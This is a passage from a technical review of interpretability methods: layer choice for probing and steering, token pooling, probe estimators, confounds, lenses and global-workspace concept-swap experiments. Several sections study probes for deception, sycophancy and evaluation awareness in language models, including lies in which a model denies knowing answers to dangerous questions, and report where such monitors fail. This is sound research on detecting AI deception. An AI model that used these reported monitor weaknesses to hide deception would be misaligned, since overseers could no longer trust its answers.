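To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues propose that steering at a layer works only if the concept is already readable there and enough layers remain to act on the change. In their formula, the effect at layer $L$ is proportional to

$$\max(0,\ a_L - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - L - \tau),$$

where $a_L$ is the probe's accuracy, $L_{\max}$ is the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds. At the last layer the second factor is zero, however accurate the probe. The formula gave the right peak for Qwen and missed Phi-4's by one layer, but it put MiniCPM's at layer 10 instead of 19. Since they fitted both thresholds separately to each model's peak, the two successes are weak support.

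Speech recognition models give mixed results on whether the layers with the most accurate probes are also the best layers to steer. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to reduce errors for groups of speakers whom the models transcribed badly, by moving the activations for their speech towards those for a better-served group. They ranked the layers by probe accuracy and by steering benefit. For speaker's sex in Whisper, the rank correlation was 0.004, with the best probe at layer 9 and the best steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, it was 0.64, with peaks at layers 13 and 12. One other setting gave −0.29, though chance could explain this. Steering did not cut the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points in any of the 22 settings they re-ran, and noise can easily reorder the layers when effects are that small.

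Further training can also move the best layer. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, looked for a direction that makes a model explain things by analogy, in seven pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained mainly to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The best layer for steering differed in six pairs. It moved from 15 to 11 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45 to 25 in Qwen-2.5-32B, but stayed at 18 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The three Gemma pairs also differed, but no layer steered the Gemma base models to any useful degree, so their "best" layers mean little. In the Qwen models, the base and instruction-tuned directions were almost the same, with peak cosine similarities above 0.93, so the best layer can evidently move even when the direction hardly changes.

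### Diffusion models and the training objective

Diffusion language models start from a sequence of masked tokens and fill in all positions over many steps, instead of writing one token after another. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared two small diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD, which have the same architecture and training text but different training losses. They steered each model towards positive and then negative sentiment, and measured how much the share of positive texts changed.

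| Model | Best layer for reading | Change from steering layers 5–7 | Change from steering layers 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 8 (84.7% accurate) | 74.2 points | 62.1 points |
| SEDD | 11 (83.2% accurate) | 38.8 points | 90.8 points |

MDLM responded more to steering at layers before the one where reading worked best, whereas in SEDD both reading and steering worked best in late layers. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss, but they studied only one trained model of each kind, so it could also come from the random start of training. Their larger models do not show which explanation is right. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and the same kind of loss as MDLM, responded most at layer 26, where the probe's accuracy of 98.0% was almost equal to its peak of 98.1% at layer 23.

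There is better evidence that the training objective shapes the layers in general. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found that neighbouring layers among LLaDA's first 13 had cosine similarities above 0.95. Qwen2.5, which writes from left to right, had no such plateau. A large shared mean can also produce high cosines, but a second test supported the finding. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems when the researchers skipped six of its layers, while Qwen2.5 kept 42% when they skipped four. Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights, kept Qwen2.5's pattern, so the starting weights matter too. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates the two causes by training a left-to-right model and a diffusion model under identical conditions, and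 attributes the difference in layer structure to the diffusion objective.

In these models, a researcher also has to choose which step to study. In MDLM's last recorded layer, topic features reached half their final strength 2% of the way through the process, and sentiment features did so 23% of the way through.

### Which tokens to use

In a left-to-right model, the last token is a natural choice because only its activation can draw on the whole text. But the model also has to use that activation to predict the next word, and need not copy every earlier detail there.

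Bajwa and Poesio compared using the last token with averaging over all the relevant tokens and with attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token. The last token did worst at detecting high-stakes situations, which depends on evidence spread over a whole conversation. On a new dataset, the best averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.774, attention pooling 0.755, and the two last-token probes about 0.69.

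For sycophancy, the order reversed. A last-token probe had the highest AUROC on new data, 0.879, and the averaging probes had the lowest. The replies followed a template, and a sycophantic reply usually differed from a candid one only in its final content word. Averaging dilutes such a local signal. If a feature has strength 3 on one token of a 12-token reply and 0 on the rest, its mean strength is only 0.25. Attention pooling did well on both behaviours because it could learn which tokens to weight, but it has more parameters and so needs more labelled examples.

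An average also depends on which tokens go into it. In the high-stakes data, markers from the chat template made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes, so Bajwa and Poesio removed them. In the deception data, the system prompt contained the word "honest" or "deceptive", so they used only the reply, which was seven of the 56 tokens. Attention can still carry the instruction into the reply, so a probe trained on the reply may partly detect what the prompt told the model to be.

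Two other mistakes make input length a false signal. Bourrel and colleagues acknowledge that their code averaged over padding, so short recordings contributed more padding than long ones. Massive activations cause a similar problem in text. If the first token has a value of 2,622 in one coordinate, as in LLaMA2-7B, it adds 262 to the mean of a 10-token text and 2.6 to the mean of a 1,000-token text. A probe could use this coordinate to separate long texts from short ones, and would look accurate whenever the two classes differed in length.

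A third option is to choose a token for its role in the text, such as the last token of a person's name or the first token of an answer. This avoids dilution but misses anything the model stores elsewhere. If the chosen word differs between the classes, the probe may detect the word rather than the property being studied. Some researchers therefore use the token just after the statement, often a full stop. Full stops can have massive activations, so researchers need to check for them there too. It is worth examining a few texts token by token before averaging, because a single token's activations can encode a plan for what the model will write later.

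### Using several layers together

Bajwa and Poesio steered a block of five layers because the effect was spread across neighbouring layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering four layers changed the joy score by 0.55, compared with 0.15 for layer 18 alone. Some of that gain comes from adding more in total, since each of the four additions was 12% of the length of the activation at its layer. Steering more layers does not always help. For sadness, 6 of the 12 pairs of layers that Wang and colleagues tried had less effect than the best single layer.

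To read a concept from activations, a researcher can concatenate the vectors from several layers and train a probe on the result. This protects against choosing one bad layer, but four layers of 4,096 numbers each give the probe 16,384 inputs, and with a few hundred examples it can fit chance patterns in the sample. The probe also no longer shows where the model represents the concept. Averaging the layers keeps the input small, but the researcher has to rescale them first so that later layers, whose vectors have larger norms, do not dominate the average.

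### A procedure for choosing

No single depth works for every model and concept, so the researcher has to choose the layer by experiment, without using the final test data.

1. Decide which tokens to use from where the evidence should be in the text. If several pooling rules are plausible, treat each combination of rule and layer as a separate candidate.
2. Set aside test data, including some from a different source. Keep texts that are variants of each other on the same side of the split.
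3. Sweep every layer using only the training data. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher trains a probe on four fifths of the data, scores it on the remaining fifth, and repeats until each fifth has served once. Both members of a contrasting pair belong in the same fold, and the means and scales for normalisation must come from the four training fifths.
4. Choose the earliest layer whose score is within the ordinary variation between folds of the best score. On a plateau like Qwen2.5-Omni's, this picks a layer near the start of the plateau, where more layers remain to act on a change.
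5. If the aim is to steer, run a second sweep that scores steering itself, on texts kept for this purpose. Xu chose layers with 100 prompts and reported results on 300 others.
6. Fix the layer, the tokens and the pooling rule, then run the test once.

The report should include the score at every layer, the level that guessing would reach, and whether the layer numbers start from zero or one. A reader can then see whether the chosen layer stands out or belongs to a plateau. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) summarises such curves by their mean, their peak, the depth of the peak and a centre of mass,

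$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_\ell a_\ell},$$

where $a_\ell$ is the accuracy at layer $\ell$. The centre of mass is less sensitive than the peak to one lucky layer, but it gives weight to accuracy that guessing would achieve. Suppose a two-way probe scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 at layers 0 to 3. The centre of mass is 1.75, near the middle, although only layer 3 contains any readable information. Subtracting the guessing rate of 0.5 from each score first moves it to 3.

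## How can labelled examples tie a direction to a concept?

Once the researcher has fixed the layer and tokens, each text yields one activation vector. To connect these vectors to a concept, the researcher labels some texts as having the concept and others as lacking it, then looks for a direction that separates the two groups of vectors. The researcher names the direction after the labelled concept, so the name is right only if the groups differ in that concept and not in something else.

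### From contrasting texts to a direction

The method has four steps:

1. Write or collect texts with the concept and texts without it, as alike as possible in every other way.
2. Run the model on both groups and record the activations.
3. Fit a direction $w$ that gives the first group higher scores, where the score of an activation $x$ is the dot product $w \cdot x$.
4. Score new texts, including some from a different source.

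In a typical pair from Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks what the model believes. One reply agrees and the other answers Kyrgyzstan. The professor's message is the same in both, so a probe trained on the replies cannot use it to tell them apart.

Three estimators are common in step 3. The simplest is the difference of means. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the concept, then

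$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

Linear discriminant analysis also uses $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix within each class, to correct for variation that has nothing to do with the label:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Logistic regression turns each score into a probability, $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x_i + b)})$, and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

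where $y_i$ is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights.

The difference of means works with few examples and has no settings to tune. The discriminant requires inverting $\Sigma$. Like whitening, this takes more vectors than there are coordinates, unless the researcher adds a small constant to the diagonal. Logistic regression runs even with few examples, but many directions may then fit the training data equally well. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image classifier for 148 concepts, such as "horse" and "car", using 50 images that showed each concept and 50 that did not. Each image had far more than 100 activations, and every probe separated its training images perfectly. A probe can do this even when the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that it has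 found the concept.

### Why a probe's weights are not the concept's pattern

A two-coordinate example shows how much the estimators can differ. Suppose activations with the concept have mean (1, 0) and those without it have mean (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so on its own it carries no information about the concept.

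The difference of means is (2, 0), which amounts to classifying by the sign of the first coordinate. Each class mean lies one standard deviation from the boundary, so the method gets about 84% of cases right. For the discriminant,

$$w = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 10.5 \\ -9.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which points the same way as (1, −0.9). The score $x_1 - 0.9x_2$ still has class means of 1 and −1, but its variance is only $1 + 0.81 - 1.62 = 0.19$. The means now lie 2.3 standard deviations from the boundary, and accuracy rises to about 99%. Given enough of this data, logistic regression would find the same direction.

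The discriminant does better because the second coordinate measures the noise in the first. For example, a text with the concept might produce the activation (−0.5, −1.6). The first coordinate alone puts it in the wrong class, but the second is also very low, which suggests that shared noise has lowered both. Subtracting 0.9 × (−1.6) from the first coordinate gives a score of 0.94, which is on the correct side.

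So the discriminant puts almost as much weight on a coordinate where the classes do not differ as on the one where they do. Researchers who study brain recordings met this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed a case in which the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel with no information about the condition as to the channel that has it. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

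They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A probe's weights are a filter. For a single direction, their formula for converting it into a pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top \Sigma_x w},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data, both classes together. In the example, the gap between the class means raises the overall variance of the first coordinate from 1 to 2. With $w = (1, -0.9)$, the numerator is (2 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (1.19, 0) and the denominator is 1.19. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows the concept in the first coordinate only. The numerator is simply the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score, so the correction takes one line of code.

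The distinction between the discriminant's weights and the concept's pattern matters even in the residual stream, where single coordinates have no assigned meaning. In the example, the angle between them is 42 degrees. A researcher who compared the weights with directions from another method would underestimate the match, and adding the weights to the activations would also shift a coordinate that the concept does not change.

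If the researcher uses the labels in place of the probe's scores, the pattern reduces to the difference of means. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show this for image classifiers in *Navigating Neural Space*. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into some images and defined the true direction by comparing each image's activations with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a trained classifier's direction was, while the classifier separated the images better. Their definition of the true direction is also based on differences, which gives the difference of means some advantage.

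Bajwa and Poesio found that the best estimator for detection in language models depended on the data. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations best in new datasets, and the difference of means detected sycophancy best.

### What else differs between the two groups

A difference of means contains every average difference between the groups, so it includes any differences in topic, length, wording or format as well as the concept. Researchers call these unwanted differences confounds, and converting weights into a pattern does not remove them.

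Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much of a probe's accuracy confounds can explain. They trained a horse probe, ran it on images without horses and collected 50 that it classified as horses. They then trained a second probe to separate those 50 images from other images without horses. They repeated this for all 148 concepts and tested both sets of probes on real examples. The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained without any example of the concept averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the false positives may share real features with the concept, as a cow does with a horse, so the result does not prove that the probes rely on background alone.

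To isolate the effect of the background, a second test replaced it with the background of an unrelated image. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for logistic regression and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means. The pasted images are also unnatural inputs for the network, which may account for part of the drop.

In text, format can play the same role as the background. Several studies train probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) points out that benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, often with lettered options. The benchmark questions were also longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113 for the user requests. Devbunova removed the length difference by sorting benchmark questions into 30 length bands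 and sampling an equal number of user requests from each. To separate purpose from format, Devbunova then had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that the probes classified as evaluation.

| Text | Trained on rows 1 and 3 | Trained on all four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
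| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detected the format. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, which rules out tone as the cue. The second probe's test texts came from the same four sources as its training texts, so its apparent success may come from recognising the dataset behind the conversational items, which were also shorter than the rest.

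### Matched pairs and held-out domains

The two texts in a matched pair differ only in the property in question, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels what they share. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 such pairs. The two versions in each pair have the same base task and match in style, length and topic, but one mentions a test and the other reads like a request for help.

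Researchers who match their examples must still choose how to word the difference between them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wordings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, then put identical tasks into all 36 combinations. Two directions from the same pair of wordings, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37, although all were meant to measure the same concept.

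The choice of wording also changed the conclusions. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score was +0.94 with one description of ordinary use and −0.82 with another. Two published studies disagree about whether larger models are more aware of evaluation, and Noël reproduced both results by changing the wording. Correlations over four models are fragile, but each wording gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test data. Adding more tasks would not have helped, since a single task recovered 99% of a wording's direction by cosine. A researcher should therefore write several wordings and report the result for each. Deception probes are similarly sensitive: *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6% of the variance in performance to the choice of instructions that tell the model to be honest or deceptive.

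A held-out domain is a set of test texts on a subject that the training data did not cover. It exposes a confound only if the confound changes between domains. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie-detection probe on one of three subjects (geography, science and history) and tested it on the other two. In all three, the lies followed an invitation to "play a fiction game", while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have detected this template. Testing on lies elicited in another way could reveal this, but changing only the subject could not, because the template stayed the same.

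Researchers can also check how well the label can be predicted without activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. If such a rule does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the concept.

### Concepts that vary together

Some confounds are real-world correlations that rewriting the examples cannot remove. In medical data, for example, sex, income and body weight are correlated. Suppose an activation equals a person's sex, coded as a number, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. A probe for income will do better than chance, even though the activation contains no other information about income. Regressing the activation on both sex and income gives income a coefficient of zero.

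*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole layers and many concepts. Its method, ICON, calculates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the others. It assigns variance shared by several concepts to the strongest contributor and reports how much variance none of them explains.

ICON was tested on simulated images for which the true importance of each concept was known. Most of the 100 candidate concepts had no influence on the network. As the correlation between these irrelevant concepts and the relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts rose by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. ICON also had the smallest error of eight methods in the two internal layers tested, but ordinary multiple regression had a slightly smaller error at the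 final output (0.14 against 0.15).

In a second experiment, Rane and colleagues audited a skin-cancer classifier whose training images did not contain a microscope-lens artefact. They added the artefact to melanoma images in the audit data. As the artefact's correlation with melanoma rose to 0.94, the linear probe's score for it rose to 12% of the total across all concepts, while ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers. When the researchers trained classifiers on images with the artefact, ICON's score rose to as much as 43%, so the method does not give every concept a low score.

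ICON's rule for shared variance is an assumption. If a model represented both sex and income, the method could credit sex with variance that belongs to income. ICON also needs labels for every concept in the analysis, while a probe needs them for only one.

### Truth probes on new kinds of falsehood

Probes for truth and deception are among the most thoroughly tested on new data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a truth probe for each of several tasks and found that the probes transferred poorly between tasks. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The paper calls this near-orthogonal, which is too strong, because a similarity just below 0.5 is far higher than random directions would have.

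*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. The study used true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of that type and worked well on the other four. But these probes scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all these types of statement together did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed even though training on a single type had not found it.

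Ying and colleagues also explain why cosine similarity is a poor guide to transfer. Activations vary mostly along a few directions, and a probe's weights along the others hardly affect its scores. They replaced the cosine with

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. But one of the two probes has to come from the new domain, so the measure cannot forecast performance on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled.

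Training a model as an assistant may widen the gap. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes for the other truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies, compared with 0.62 in the assistant version.

### Deception and other safety-relevant behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio's results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much a probe's performance depends on the similarity between the training and test data. Each figure is the AUROC of the best of five probes.

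| Behaviour | Held-out training data | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.992 (AI Liar) |
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |

In AI Liar, as in the training data, the replies are identical and only the system prompt makes one of them deceptive. In Roleplaying, the replies differ. A probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the gap, but they did not test larger models.

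Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.983 on new examples from that dataset and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test datasets, they scored below 0.5, ranking honest answers above lies. Training on all the datasets except the one being tested raised the average to 0.850. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues did better, but its training data included every kind of lie.

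The hardest dataset contains lies about knowledge, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question although earlier tests showed that it does. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. To remove this cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the words "I do not know the answer." They had built several directions from the difference between the model's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. On the identical replies, the best of their three main directions had an AUROC of 0.721, while random directions reached up to 0.733.

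They then built a direction specifically for knowledge, using 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after each question. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies, about as well as an ordinary deception probe at the same layer, which scored 0.779. The knowledge direction also beat random directions clearly on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. Because the identical replies followed different questions, the direction may partly reflect what the questions were about.

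AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples within one dataset, so a probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor detector. The same deception probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on all the lies about knowledge, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. Even when each dataset had its own threshold, set to flag 1% of its honest answers, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

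Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032, and choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results.

### What the label means

A researcher needs some knowledge of what lying is to decide which examples count as lies. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. It defines the model's belief as what the model consistently says when nothing pressures it to lie. To apply this definition, a researcher has to question the model before labelling its replies. For their knowledge direction, Al Zami and colleagues similarly checked that Llama correctly answered all 70 candidate questions it was supposed to know.

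Defining a concept differently when labelling examples can reverse a probe's results. In one dataset, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labelled its true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe had partly learned ordinary truth with the labels switched.

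Sycophancy also has competing definitions. Bajwa and Poesio label a reply sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim, even if the model lacks the correct information. Ying and colleagues first ask the question without a user's opinion and count only cases where the model later changes its answer to match the user's, which separates deference to the user from a lack of information.

The choice of negative examples matters as much. Bajwa and Poesio included cases where the user was right and the model agreed, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement alone, but these cases made up only 29% of the negatives. A detector that responded only to agreement would rank sycophantic replies above the other 71% and tie them with the 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic data had the same mix, the best probe's 0.879 would be barely higher. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge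 that they did not test sycophantic against genuine agreement, which would show whether the probe detects more than agreement.

Other labels require specialist knowledge. Whether a question about a drug dose is high-stakes depends on the drug, yet GPT-4o labelled the real conversations in the table. Auditing a skin-cancer classifier requires someone who knows that clinical photographs often contain rulers, plasters and pen marks. ICON can show that the listed concepts leave much of a layer's variance unexplained, but it cannot identify the missing concept.

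## What can be found without labelled examples?

With labelled examples, a researcher can test only for concepts they already have in mind. Unsupervised methods search for structure in the recorded activations, either alone or together with the model's vocabulary, and the researcher then interprets and names any structure found.

### Principal components and clusters

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the direction along which activations vary most. This is the unit vector $w$ that maximizes $w^\top \Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the activations' covariance matrix. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. PCA does not depend on the residual stream's arbitrary axes, because rotating the activations rotates the components with them. The researcher names a component by reading the texts that score highest and lowest on it.

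A direction with a lot of variance may matter little to the model. Suppose the topic of a text moves activations along one direction with a standard deviation of 10, and negation moves them along another with a standard deviation of 1. The topic direction then accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variance along the two directions, but the model's answer to a yes-or-no question could depend entirely on negation. The ranking of directions by variance also depends on the texts. If half of them are computer code, the first principal component may only separate code from prose, and a few massive activations can dominate that component instead.

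The right-angle rule can also make PCA mix features whose directions are not at right angles. Suppose two independent features are equally variable and have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between them, and accounts for 80% of the variance. It tracks the sum of the two features and the second component tracks their difference, so neither component matches a feature. PCA also returns no more components than there are dimensions, so it cannot list all the features of a model that uses superposition.

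Clustering sorts activations into groups instead of looking for directions. The common k-means algorithm chooses $k$ centres that minimise the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre. It returns $k$ groups whether or not the data contain any. If it splits a single bell curve in two, the centres account for 64% of the variance, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of two kinds of text. Both methods are quick ways to spot differences in language, format or length, but any component or cluster they find needs further testing.

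### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Lenses avoid the naming problem because their output is already a list of words. In symbols, the logit lens of an intermediate activation $h_\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. This gives the prediction that the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

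*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, tries this on the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At layer 15 and just above, the lens returns possible next words such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Earlier layers may contain the same information in a form that the unembedding cannot decode.

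The tuned lens tries to correct this with a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{tuned\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, so it is useful for finding when the answer becomes predictable, but it can hide the intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic applied several lenses to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step was Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its list.

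They also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens almost entirely because of $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens's readings from those layers may therefore reflect the bias towards common tokens that Gupta and colleagues checked for, and show almost nothing about the text.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, from derivatives. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens averages these matrices over positions and texts:

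$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{J\text{-}lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Multiplying by $J_\ell$ converts the activation into the coordinates of the final layer, where the unembedding can read it. Suppose that in two dimensions the unembedding looks for "the" along (1, 0) and for "spider" along (0, 1), and that later layers usually move whatever is in the first coordinate to the second. For the activation (2, 0), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0. If

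$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

then $J_\ell h_\ell = (0, 2)$ and the scores are reversed.

A Jacobian from one text would mix the general meaning of an activation with its particular use in that text, so the J-lens averages over many texts to keep what they have in common. The standard version uses 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, but ten texts were enough to beat the other two lenses. On the Gemma prompt above, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" entered the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, well before it appeared in the logit lens.

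The tuned lens and the J-lens both use a matrix for each layer, but they give very different results. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. The tuned lens uses a fitted map, which captures everything that tends to follow from an activation, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a change too small to set off much of that further computation.

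Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word. The researchers do not consider this a flaw, because they designed the J-lens to show words the model could output at some point rather than to predict its next word.

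*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens predicted the next word less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This was the main test. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the following few words, which is stronger evidence against it. Neither test measured whether the lens could find an unspoken intermediate concept, so the post does not contradict the result for Claude. It suggests that a researcher should check the lens on each new model, particularly a small one.

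A lens can score well without using any information from the activation, because the next token is often a common one. In the same post, the J-lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers after its author removed all but the largest 1% of entries from $J_\ell$. But across 60 prompts it had produced only nine different top words, all filler such as commas.

### The global workspace experiments

The J-lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the stream, which is the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious and specialised, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-lens directions play a similar role to this workspace in Claude, without taking a position on whether Claude has experiences.

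Most of the tests swap one concept for another. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", the researchers work out how much of each the activation contains and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3.3, 0.4) contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". After the swap, it contains 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", so it becomes (2.3, 2.4).

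When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a poem, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan had also affected the word before the rhyme.

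A shared workspace should make one concept available for many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the paper, gives the example of swapping France for China, which changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The full results are more mixed. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps mostly failed when the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or represent them along directions that do not match the number tokens.

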